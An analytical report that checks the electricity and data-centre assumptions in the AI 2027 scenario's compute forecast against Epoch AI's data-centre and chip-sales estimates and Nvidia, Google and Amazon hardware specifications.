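# Power and data-centre assumptions in the AI 2027 compute forecast

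## What AI 2027 says about power

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop over the rest of the decade. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. In it, AI agents start out useful but unreliable in mid-2025, take over most AI research during 2027, and by December of that year outperform the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending AI kills almost everyone, and in the other a slowdown leaves humans in control. The leading American company, OpenBrain, is fictional, to avoid singling out a real firm. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional. From mid-2026 the Chinese government gathers DeepCent's chips in a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

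AI models run on specialised chips in large data centres, and much of the plot of AI 2027 depends on who has how many chips. OpenBrain's new data centres in late 2025 can train a model with about 500 times the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. Data centres like these need a lot of electricity, so AI 2027 had to give figures in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). Those figures are unusually easy to check because they depend on physical equipment such as substations, unlike the question of whether an AI system has good "research taste", which is a matter of opinion.

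Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to research governance at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a highly ranked competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy organisation. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable. The fifth author, Romeo Dean, did most of the work on the chip and power figures. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Dean specialises in forecasting AI chip production and use, and was finishing a computer science master's degree at Harvard.

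*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of several research supplements to the scenario, supplies most of the quantities behind the story. It estimates how many AI chips the world would make through 2027, who would own and use them, what OpenBrain would do with its share, and how much money and electricity all of this would require. It measures computing in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. In the forecast, the world's stock grows tenfold, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, and the leading company's share rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20%. To calculate the electricity required, Dean also needed the number of watts per H100e.

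### How firmly the authors hold the figures

Each of the supplement's five sections opens with a status line. Dean called the sections on chip production (Section 1), the distribution of chips among companies (Section 2), the automation of AI research (Section 4) and industry metrics (Section 5) "uncertain but informed". Dean described Section 3, on how the leading company divides its computing between tasks, as a best guess and not an informed forecast.

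In the summary at the top of the supplement, Dean described Sections 1 and 2 as relatively informed and independent of the AI 2027 story, and Sections 3 to 5 as far more conditional on AI improving as fast as it does in the story. The power figures fall into both groups, with the yearly world totals in Section 1 and the leading company's power needs in Section 5.

I don't think that the two gradings contradict each other

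A forecast can rest on good public information and still hold only if AI takes off on schedule. If AI has not automated research by late 2027 and OpenBrain's real counterparts fall short of their 10 GW, the condition behind Dean's forecast will have failed, which is not quite the same as the forecast failing. Section 1 also depends partly on the story. Dean raised the 2027 figure for chip efficiency from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100, on the assumption that AI companies would by then be automating chip design. The adjustment is small, about 9%, and affects only the last year.

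The web version of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows. For 2025 and 2026, the forecast mostly extends straight-line trends in computing, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI begins to speed up AI research, and the scenario says the resulting progress could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than it describes. A November 2025 note adds that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The end of 2026 is a fair time to check the power figures because it is the end of the period the team trusted more.

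The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that quantitative measures overall had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that growth in computing was mostly on pace, with the size of the largest training run as a possible exception. Seven of the 15 numbers graded concerned computing. The project averaged by category so that these seven would not dominate, explaining that most of its uncertainty lies in what a given amount of computing can achieve. By that reasoning, accurate power forecasts would do little to support the rest of the scenario.

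### The figures

The table collects the power totals from the scenario and the supplement, with the wording that the authors attached to each.

| Whose power | Date | Figure | Authors' wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI | 2023 | 5 GW | datacenter power requirement | Dean, Section 1 table |
| World AI | 2024 | 9 GW | datacenter power requirement | Dean, Section 1 table |
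| World AI | 2025 | 15 GW | datacenter power requirement | Dean, Section 1 table |
| World AI | 2026 | 29 GW | datacenter power requirement | Dean, Section 1 table |
| World AI | 2026 | 38 GW | peak power | AI Futures Project, "Key Metrics 2026" chart |
| World AI | 2027 | 62 GW | datacenter power requirement | Dean, Section 1 table |
| World AI | December 2027 | 60 GW | power usage | Dean, summary |
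| US AI | during 2025 | over 5 GW added | AI power draw | Kokotajlo and colleagues, footnote to early 2026 |
| US AI | 2026 | 33 GW | share of US power | AI Futures Project, "Key Metrics 2026" chart |
| US AI | December 2027 | 50 GW | power usage | Dean, summary |
| OpenBrain | late 2025 | 2 GW | power draw online | Kokotajlo and colleagues, footnote to late 2025 |
| OpenBrain | 2026 | 6 GW | peak power | AI Futures Project, "Key Metrics 2026" chart |
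| OpenBrain | December 2027 | about 10 GW | power usage | Dean, summary |
| Chinese zone | February 2027 | 2 GW | power draw | Kokotajlo and colleagues, footnote to February 2027 |
| Chinese zone | August 2027 | 4 GW | power draw | Kokotajlo and colleagues, footnote to August 2027 |

The same team gives two different world totals for 2026, 29 and 38 GW. The rows also describe different kinds of sites. OpenBrain's 2 GW in late 2025 powers 2.5 million H100e across a network of US campuses joined by fibre-optic cable. The Chinese zone is a single site that holds 2 million H100e in February 2027 and 5 million by August, which is 60% of all the AI computing in China. A real 2 GW campus is thus comparable to the zone in February 2027, while OpenBrain's figures should be compared with a company's whole fleet.

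AI 2027 also gives some of the American figures as percentages of the country's projected generating capacity, the most that all its power plants could produce at once. The 33 GW in 2026 is 2.5% of 1,340 GW, and the 50 GW in 2027 is around 3.5% of 1,350 GW. Americans use far less than full capacity on average, so AI's share of the electricity actually consumed would be higher.

### One site, several numbers

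Power figures described as "requirement", "peak power", "usage" or "draw" are easy to confuse, and they can differ enough to make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose a company announces a campus of 1,000 megawatts (MW), or 1 gigawatt (GW), roughly enough to supply a million American homes.

Suppose the 1,000 MW is facility power, the most that the finished campus could need at one moment. Part of it goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and the rest, called IT power, runs the servers, network and storage. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE). At a PUE of 1.4, the campus has 714 MW of IT power, and at 1.2 it has 833 MW. If the company instead meant 1,000 MW of IT power, the campus would need 1,200 to 1,400 MW in total.

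Even IT power is much more than the AI chips use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, broke down the power use of a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems. A server needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips, because it also contains ordinary processors and connections. Switches and other equipment outside the servers multiply this by 1.14, and cooling and losses multiply it by another 1.4, so the whole data centre needs 2.44 times the power of its AI chips. Only about 410 MW of the imaginary campus's 1,000 MW would reach the AI chips. Multiplying the number of chips by the wattage on the chip's data sheet therefore leaves out more than half of the load.

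Engineers usually average PUE over a year of operation. Epoch AI instead uses the ratio at full load, which it calls peak PUE. This tends to be slightly higher than the average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025, but deciding how large a grid connection a Google campus needs would require the peak figure.

Data centres draw less than their full capacity on average because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of large AI data centres at 60% to 80% of capacity. At that rate, the campus would average 600 to 800 MW and consume between 5.3 and 7.0 terawatt-hours in a year. Comparisons with a country's annual electricity use should use this average, while comparisons with generating capacity or a grid connection should use the peak.

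These figures assume a finished campus. The 1,000 MW is announced capacity, which is what the company says the site will eventually have. If only three of ten equal buildings are working, delivered capacity is 300 MW of facility power, or 250 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, and average consumption is perhaps 180 to 240 MW. Accurate news reports from the same week could therefore give the campus's power as 1,000, 833, 300, 250 or 200 MW. In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese zone has power in place in mid-2026 for the largest centralised cluster in the world, but it is at least a year away from having the chips to fill it. This report does not count that unused power as delivered capacity, which requires equipment that is installed and working.

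How much computing the campus can hold also depends on its chips, because newer ones do more per watt. At Dean's 2024 average of 1.0 kilowatt of data-centre power per H100e, 1,000 MW of facility power would support a million H100e. At the 2027 figure of 550 watts, it would support 1.8 million.

The sources define the H100e, at least, in nearly the same way. Dean measured chips by Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, and gave the H100 a score of about 15,800. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Eight times 1,979 is 15,832, so the two measures agree. Dean also left out weak chips, roughly those less than a quarter as efficient as the H100.

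AI 2027's power figures appear to be facility power at its peak. The supplement labels its totals "datacenter power requirement" and its figures for individual chips "datacenter peak power usage". The scenario's less precise word "draw" seems to mean the same, since 2 million H100e on 2 GW is 1 kilowatt each, the peak figure that Dean lists for an H100. Delivered facility power is therefore the right comparison for the forecast. Announced capacity would make the forecast look more accurate than it is, and IT power or average consumption would make it look less accurate.

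### How Epoch AI estimates delivered capacity

Companies seldom publish how much power their sites can draw on a given day, so outsiders have to estimate it. The most detailed public estimates are in Epoch AI's database of AI data centres. In November 2026 it covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, which implies an average peak PUE of about 1.3.

Epoch AI first finds the sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases, and sometimes by searching satellite images for buildings that look like a company's earlier ones. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the walls or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To see the cooling equipment, Epoch AI buys sharper images,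 in which a pixel covers 30 centimetres or less and an analyst can count the fans on each unit.

The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, and something has to carry that heat away. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation then takes two steps:

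IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies. Without site-specific evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. For example, Epoch AI's record for one Texas site in March 2026 converts 206 MW of IT power to 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4.

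A Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, is a best-case example of the method. The model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from the site's seven cooling towers, which have two 5.5-metre fans each. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

Air-quality permits can also help estimate a site's power. American data centres normally need one for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak need, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly much lower. Where the number and type of chips are known, Epoch AI prefers to multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 to account for other equipment. It considers this more reliable than counting fans, but chip numbers are harder to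 get. For other sites, it estimates the probable number of chips from the power, so their H100e figures are not an independent check on their power.

Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If it put the partly built campus at 250 MW of IT power, the real value would be between about 180 and 350 MW four times out of five, which is a wide range for one site. When many sites are added together, independent errors partly cancel, but an error in a shared assumption, such as the default PUE, does not. Epoch AI also reports that its cooling model's results fall between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence. The researchers had tuned the model on those same values, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

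The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI's staff mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 GW, which they recognised as impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings pose the opposite problem because they can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

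Epoch AI's own headline numbers are also not directly comparable with each other. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which launched the database with 13 American sites, tracked facility power, whereas its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked sites by IT power. A site that "crosses 1 GW" in the launch article has therefore met a lower threshold than one listed at 1 GW in the ranking.

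The database is also far from complete. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Dividing the database's gigawatts by 0.46 gives only a rough idea of the world's total power use, because the 46% is a share of computing and older chips need more watts for each H100e. With some exceptions, Epoch AI includes only sites that began operating in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 MW of IT power when finished. It adds planned sites only once construction has started and completion looks likely. Who uses a site, and how much of it, is often secret, so adding up one company's fleet is harder than measuring one campus. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to compensate, but permits are harder to find in many countries, so a foreign site's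 absence from the database is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

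## How much power one unit of AI computing needs

To convert a stock of chips into gigawatts, Dean estimated how much data-centre power each H100e requires. The estimate starts from three generations of Nvidia chips: the H100, the B200 (Blackwell generation) and Rubin, which had not shipped when the supplement came out.

| Chip | Main years of use | Performance (H100 = 1) | Data-centre power per chip | Performance per kilowatt | Power per H100e |
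|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2023–24 | 1 | 1,000 W | 1.0 | 1,000 W |
| B200 | 2025–26 | 2.5 | 1,700 W | 1.47 | 680 W |
| Rubin | 2027–28 | 6 | about 3,300 W | 1.81 | 550 W |

A B200 does 2.5 times the work of an H100 on 1.7 times the power, so its efficiency ratio is 2.5 ÷ 1.7, or 1.47. For Rubin, 6 ÷ 3.3 gives 1.81. The last column is the H100's 1,000 W divided by each ratio.

The speed and power in the Rubin row are both projections. Dean expected a 1.2-fold gain in speed over the B200 from a larger chip, 1.7-fold from a newer manufacturing process and 1.1-fold from everything else. These multiply to about 2.2, but the supplement uses 2.4, which takes the speed from 2.5 for the B200 to 6 for Rubin. The 3,300 W figure is calculated from that speed and an assumption that Rubin would be 25% more efficient than the B200. In another note, Dean expected Rubin to improve on Blackwell by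 proportionally more than Blackwell improved on the H100. Blackwell's improvement was 47%, so the 25% assumption seems to contradict that note.

Nvidia published more details of Rubin at its GTC conference in March 2025, a few weeks before AI 2027 came out. Dean said in a footnote that the forecast did not yet take the announcement into account, so the row that matters most for 2027 was already out of date at publication.

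### New chips or the whole stock

In the supplement, power per H100e falls from 1.3 kW in 2023 to 1.0 kW in 2024, 750 W in 2025, 700 W in 2026 and 550 W in 2027. The 2024 figure is the H100's, and the 2027 figure is Rubin's. The 2025 and 2026 figures are close to the B200's 680 W, with some older chips mixed in. If H100-class chips supplied 22% of the computing and B200s the rest, the average would be 750 W. If H100-class chips supplied 6%, it would be 700 W. The 2023 figure is higher than the H100's because many of that year's chips were older and less efficient.

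Dean did not say whether each figure describes the chips made that year or every chip in use. The difference matters because Dean assumed that chips stay in service for roughly four years. The world totals suggest that the figures describe new chips. Multiplying the full 2027 stock of 100 million H100e by 550 W gives 55 GW, but the supplement lists 62 GW. Adding 60 million new H100e at 550 W to the 29 GW already in use in 2026 gives exactly 62 GW. The same method reproduces the earlier totals to within about 1 GW if the oldest chips retire first. The average across all chips at the end of 2027 is therefore 620 W, and applying 550 W to the whole stock gives a total about 11% too low.

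Dean assumed an average PUE without giving its value, and did not list the allowance for processors, switches and other equipment around the AI chips. The three chips in the conversion are all Nvidia's, although Dean thought that other companies supplied about 40% of AI computing. The supplement's justification is that rival chips depend on the same advances in manufacturing and should improve at a similar rate. Even if they do, they could still need a different amount of power per unit of computing than Nvidia's chips.

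### The hardware as shipped

A chip's thermal design power (TDP), listed on its data sheet, is roughly the most power it can draw continuously. An H100's TDP is 700 W. Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, and Mytton's *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?* gives the server's maximum power as 10,200 W. Even before counting cooling, that is 1,275 W per chip, well over Dean's 1,000 W.

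The same calculation works for newer systems, using the allowances from Epoch AI that the previous section described:

Facility power per H100e = server power per chip × 1.14 × peak PUE ÷ H100e per chip

For Blackwell, Nvidia moved from servers of eight chips to racks of 72. The GB200 rack has a TDP of 132 kW, according to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, cited in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server*. Nvidia lists the rack's 8-bit performance as 720 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations. Most AI training does not use sparsity, so the comparable figure is 360 petaflops, or 2.5 H100e per chip.

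The GB300, which uses an upgraded chip called Blackwell Ultra, has the same 8-bit speed on Nvidia's specification sheet. It uses at least as much power. ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72* cites a manufacturer's brochure that lists 132 to 140 kW per rack. According to Lockwood's technical notes, each chip's maximum power rose from 1,200 to 1,400 W. That increase would add 14.4 kW to a rack, which suggests that the top of the brochure's range is closer to the actual figure.

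For Vera Rubin, the rack system built around the Rubin chip, Nvidia states that a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips. That works out to 2,500 W per chip.

Google and Amazon design their own chips. Epoch AI's sales data list a TDP of 225 W for Google's TPU v5e, 540 W for the v5p, 380 W for the v6e and 500 W for Amazon's Trainium 2. To estimate the power used by all the IT equipment, Epoch AI multiplies these figures by 1.74, a factor borrowed from Nvidia's GB200, so the estimates are rougher than those for Nvidia's chips.

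| System | H100e per chip (8-bit) | IT power per chip | Facility power per H100e | Dean's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 1.0 | 1,450 W | 1,740–2,030 W | 1,000 W |
| GB200 rack | 2.5 | 2,090 W | 990–1,160 W | 680 W |
| GB300 rack | 2.5 | 2,090–2,220 W | 990–1,230 W | none |
| Vera Rubin rack | 8.8 | 2,500 W | 340–400 W | 550 W |
| TPU v5e | 0.20 | 390 W | 2,370 W | none |
| TPU v5p | 0.46 | 940 W | 2,430 W | none |
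| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 660 W | 860 W | none |
| Trainium 2 | 0.67 | 870 W | 1,550 W | none |

The ranges for Nvidia's systems cover a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. Google and Amazon run efficient sites, so their rows use 1.2.

Dean's figures are too low for the chips that companies installed through 2026 and too high for the ones they will install in 2027. An H100 needs 1.7 to 2 times the power in the forecast, and a GB200 needs about 1.5 to 1.7 times. Rubin needs roughly a third less than the forecast figure.

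Dean's estimate of the efficiency gain between chip generations was more accurate. Between Nvidia's H100 and GB200, TDP per chip rose from 700 W to 1,200 W, a factor of 1.71, while performance rose about 2.5 times. Performance per watt therefore rose 1.47 times, exactly the ratio in the supplement. The full systems improved by more, about 1.76 times, because the new racks use less power on everything around the chips. The shortfall comes mostly from the starting point of 1,000 W for an H100. The small drop from 750 W in 2025 to 700 W in 2026 also matches events, since the GB300 brought no gain in 8-bit performance over the GB200.

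One possible explanation is that 1,000 W is closer to what an H100 uses on average, although the supplement's figures are for peak power. Mytton warns that chips rarely reach their TDP in real work. At the usual 60% to 80% of capacity, a GB200 would average between about 600 and 930 W per H100e, a range that includes Dean's 680 W. An H100 would average at least 1,050 W, only slightly above the supplement's figure.

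The Rubin row is the least certain. Nvidia does not specify whether the 100 MW includes cooling. The table treats it as IT power, but if it covers the whole facility, the result falls to about 280 W per H100e. The 2,500 W per chip may also be too low. It depends on Nvidia's own design for the site and is only 20% more than a GB200 chip needs, which seems low for a chip that is 3.5 times as fast at 8-bit work. Using Dean's 3,300 W per chip instead would give 370 W per H100e, still well below 550 W.

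### Why the number format matters

All of these Rubin results depend on counting the chip's speed in 8-bit numbers. If the speed is counted in 16-bit numbers instead, the same power draw works out to 740 to 870 W per H100e, which makes the forecast too optimistic rather than too pessimistic.

AI models consist of billions of numbers, and a chip can store each one in more or fewer bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but the circuits that multiply the numbers are smaller and the chip has less data to move, so it performs more operations for the same power. On most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. The GB200 has the same ratio between the two formats, so it counts as the same number of H100e in either one.

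Rubin is an exception to this pattern. Nvidia lists 4 petaflops per chip at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits for training. Going from 16 to 8 bits makes the chip 4.4 times faster, because Nvidia put most of the improvement into the smaller formats. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, calculated that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 4 and 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16. A Rubin chip is therefore worth 4 H100e when measured at 16 bits and 8.8 when measured at 8 bits.

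Dean's unit leaves open whether to measure chips at 16-bit or 8-bit precision. An H100 has the same Total Processing Performance at both, about 15,800, but Rubin has 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits. The supplement's chip table uses 16-bit speeds, and Rubin fell a third short of the 6 petaflops projected there. With the usual doubling of speed at 8 bits, that projection would imply 12 petaflops, which Rubin exceeded by nearly half.

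The 8-bit count is closer to how companies use the chips. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, and its *AI Chip Sales* reports that the format is also widespread in inference, the everyday running of finished models. The 16-bit count mostly measures a capability that these companies don't use. It is still the right measure for work that needs the extra precision, and Rubin is a modest improvement for that work.

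Even measuring performance at 8 bits can miss part of the gain from newer chips. The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 8 bits, but it is 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits. Memory and the links between chips also affect how quickly a model can answer. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a new index that includes both. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing. Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin will produce up to ten times as much text per megawatt as the GB200, but that figure is for one model under favourable settings. The 8-bit specifications imply a gain of about three times.

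The number format used to count H100e changes how many real chips a given number of H100e stands for, but not how much electricity each chip uses. A stock of 100 million H100e made entirely of Rubin chips would be 25 million chips by the 16-bit count and 11 million by the 8-bit count. A comparison with the forecast therefore has to use the same format to count H100e and to calculate the power per H100e.

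### Checks against real sites

Specifications describe equipment at its limit, so it helps to compare them with working data centres, but few sites allow this. Epoch AI gives both power and H100e for the largest campuses, but it often estimates the chips from the power (see the previous section). Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has 636 MW of IT power and 769,000 H100e, or 827 W per H100e. The GB200's specifications give the same figure for IT power, but the match probably reflects Epoch AI's method and is not evidence that the specifications are right.

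xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, is a better test because xAI filled it with a known type of chip. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes it as a 140 MW site. If it opened with 100,000 H100s, the size that Epoch AI gives for the leading data centres of mid-2024, it had 1,400 W per chip, close to the 1,450 W of IT power in the table. If the 140 MW also covered cooling, the specifications overstate the need by a fifth or more. Either way, the site had about 40% more power per chip than Dean assumed.

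Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, provides a check on the power estimate for Trainium 2. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, cite Amazon's statement that a million of the chips would be online there by the end of 2025. Epoch AI now credits the campus with 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, equivalent to about 1.2 million chips at 855 W each. The estimate from the chip's TDP is 870 W, so close that one figure may derive from the other, but Amazon's count at least shows that the number of chips is about right. With cooling, the campus needs around 1,500 W per H100e, twice Dean's figure for new chips in 2025.

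A Google site in Omaha shows how much the power needed per H100e depends on the age of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 237 MW of IT power for 199,000 H100e, supplied by a mixture of four TPU models. That is about 1,430 W per H100e with cooling. Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which would bring the average down to about 520 W, slightly below the supplement's figure for new chips in 2027.

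The average for all the world's chips is also higher than the forecast, at about 1,700 W per H100e compared with the 830 W that Dean's totals for 2025 imply. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the chips in Epoch AI's sales database required over 10 GW. Dividing 10 GW by 15 million gives 670 W per H100e, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the 10 GW covers the chips alone, without servers or cooling. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to include them, which raises the average to about 1,700 W.

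### How fast efficiency improves

Dean assumed that energy efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.26 a year, citing a trend from Epoch AI. The yearly series improves slightly more slowly, by an average factor of 1.24 a year from 2023 to 2027, or 1.22 a year from 2024 to 2027. Applying the 1.26 factor strictly to the 2024 figure of 1,000 W would have given 500 W for 2027.

The 26% figure covers a broad set of chips used for machine learning. In the same analysis, Epoch AI put the gain for leading AI chips at 40% a year. That rate comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which compared chips on 16-bit work. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave roughly 40% in late 2026. The 40% rate seems better for this forecast because the companies that buy most AI chips buy the leading ones. Applied to the same 1,000 W, it gives 364 W in 2027.

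The hardware in the table allows a rough check of Dean's assumption. H100s began shipping in late 2022, and Rubin reached full production about four years later, in 2026. By the 8-bit count, the IT power needed per H100e fell by a factor of 5.1 over that time, which means efficiency improved by 51% a year. By the 16-bit count, it fell by a factor of 2.4, or 24% a year, almost exactly as Dean assumes. These trends are weak evidence because they rest on two data points, and the Rubin figure comes from its manufacturer. Still, much of the recent progress came from switching to smaller number formats, which cannot continue for long at the same pace because few bits are left to remove.

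### What a 20% error does

Total power is the number of H100e multiplied by the power each one needs, so a 20% error in power per H100e produces a 20% error in the total. At 550 W each, 100 million H100e need 55 GW, and a 20% error changes that by 11 GW, to 44 or 66 GW. At 620 W, the average for the whole stock, they need 62 GW, with a range of about 50 to 74 GW. Either error is larger than the 10 GW forecast for OpenBrain in December 2027.

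The errors in the hardware comparison are larger than 20%, but they partly offset each other. If the 60 million H100e that Dean expected in 2027 were all Rubin chips at 340 to 400 W, they would need 20 to 24 GW, less than the 33 GW the supplement allows. The other 40 million H100e would be older chips, and every extra 100 W per H100e for those chips would add 4 GW to the total.

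## The world total

Dean's estimate of power per H100e was too low for the chips companies installed through 2026, but the world totals could still be roughly right if Dean also overestimated the number of chips.

### From factories to a stock of chips

Dean started with the supply chain. An AI chip needs a silicon wafer, the disc on which a factory prints the circuits. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside the processor, and advanced packaging to join the two. Dean did not expect wafers to run short. In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, produced enough suitable wafers for about 70 million chips the size of an H100. AI used about 3% of those wafers, enough for about 2 million chips.

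Packaging and memory looked like tighter constraints. Dean expected factories to double their capacity for both each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and need taller memory stacks. The total area of AI chips would therefore grow about 1.65 times a year. Computing power per unit of area would also grow about 1.35 times a year, a historical trend that Dean took from Epoch AI. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of about 2.2 times a year in new computing power.

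| Year | AI chip area made (millions of H100-sized chips) | Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | New H100e (millions) | Stock at year end (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1.22 | 11 | 18 |
| 2026 | 16 | 1.64 | 25 | 40 |
| 2027 | 25 | 2.4 | 60 | 100 |

The number of new H100e each year is the area times the performance, with some rounding (the product for 2026 is 26 million). The stock starts from 2 million H100e that Dean assumed existed before 2023. Adding every year's production to those 2 million gives 45 million by the end of 2026, so Dean must have retired 5 million by then. This does not quite fit the supplement's assumption that chips last about four years, because only 4 million existed at the end of 2023. The discrepancy hardly matters, since keeping exactly four years of production would give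 43 million in 2026 and 101 million in 2027.

### From the stock to gigawatts

Dean appears to have calculated the power used by each year's new chips from that year's power per H100e, and to have retired the oldest chips first (see the previous section). The table compares this method with two simpler ones.

| Year | Whole stock at that year's rate | Each year's chips at their own rate, none retired | Each year's chips at their own rate, oldest retired | Published total |
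|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.2 GW | 5.2 GW | 5.2 GW | 5 GW |
| 2024 | 8.5 GW | 10.2 GW | 9.6 GW | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 13.5 GW | 18.5 GW | 15.9 GW | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 28.0 GW | 36.0 GW | 29.8 GW | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 55.0 GW | 69.0 GW | 62.8 GW | 62 GW |

The published totals for 2026 and 2027 fall between the results of the two simpler methods. Using the number of retirements implied by the supplement's stock figures gives a result that rounds down to the published total in all five years. Five matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so Dean probably calculated the totals this way, and 29 and 62 GW follow correctly from the supplement's inputs.

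### Why the scenario has 38 GW

The scenario's chart for 2026 puts peak AI power at 38 GW worldwide, almost a third more than the supplement's 29 GW. Neither document explains the difference.

One possible reason is that the chart leaves out retirements, but the total without them is 36 GW, still short of 38 GW. Dean may also have worked in the opposite direction, from the leading company's power to the world's, as in the supplement's section on industry metrics. The chart gives OpenBrain 6 GW in 2026, and the supplement gives the leader 14% of the world's computing for the year to March 2027 and 16% for the months after. Dividing 6 GW by 16% gives 37.5 GW, which rounds to 38. But dividing by 14% gives 43 GW, and the 6 GW is itself rounded, so the match could be luck. The chart may also come from an earlier version of the model. The formulas in the full spreadsheet, which Dean links to below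 the table of totals, would be better evidence than these reconstructions.

The two totals imply quite different hardware, because 29 GW spread over 40 million H100e is 725 W each, while 38 GW is 950 W each. The 950 W figure is much closer to the 990 W or more that a Blackwell system needs. The choice of total also affects the US figures. The scenario's 33 GW for the United States is 87% of 38 GW, and the same share of 29 GW would be only 25 GW.

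### How many chips the world has

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock from the sales of five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Dean had forecast 18 million.

Some of those chips were still in boxes or in unfinished data centres. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, although by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. Chip companies can also record a sale before the data centre receives the chips. Epoch AI calculates that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay between sale and operation was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. Dean's figure of 18 million falls between the number sold and the number probably running, so it was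 a good estimate.

Dean's path to that number was less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock was just under 7 million H100e at the end of 2024 and tripled during 2025. Dean put it at 8.5 million and expected it to roughly double. Part of the difference in the 2024 figures arises because Dean included older chips, while Epoch AI's records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the other companies. Sales of new chips are easier to compare. About 13 million H100e were sold in 2025, while the supplement forecast 11 million.

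Sales figures for the last months of 2026 are not available yet, so any year-end total is an extrapolation. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that held for the whole of 2026, companies would sell another 33 million H100e that year, raising the total from 20 million to 53 million. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the whole stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. The same growth in 2026 would bring the total to 52 million.

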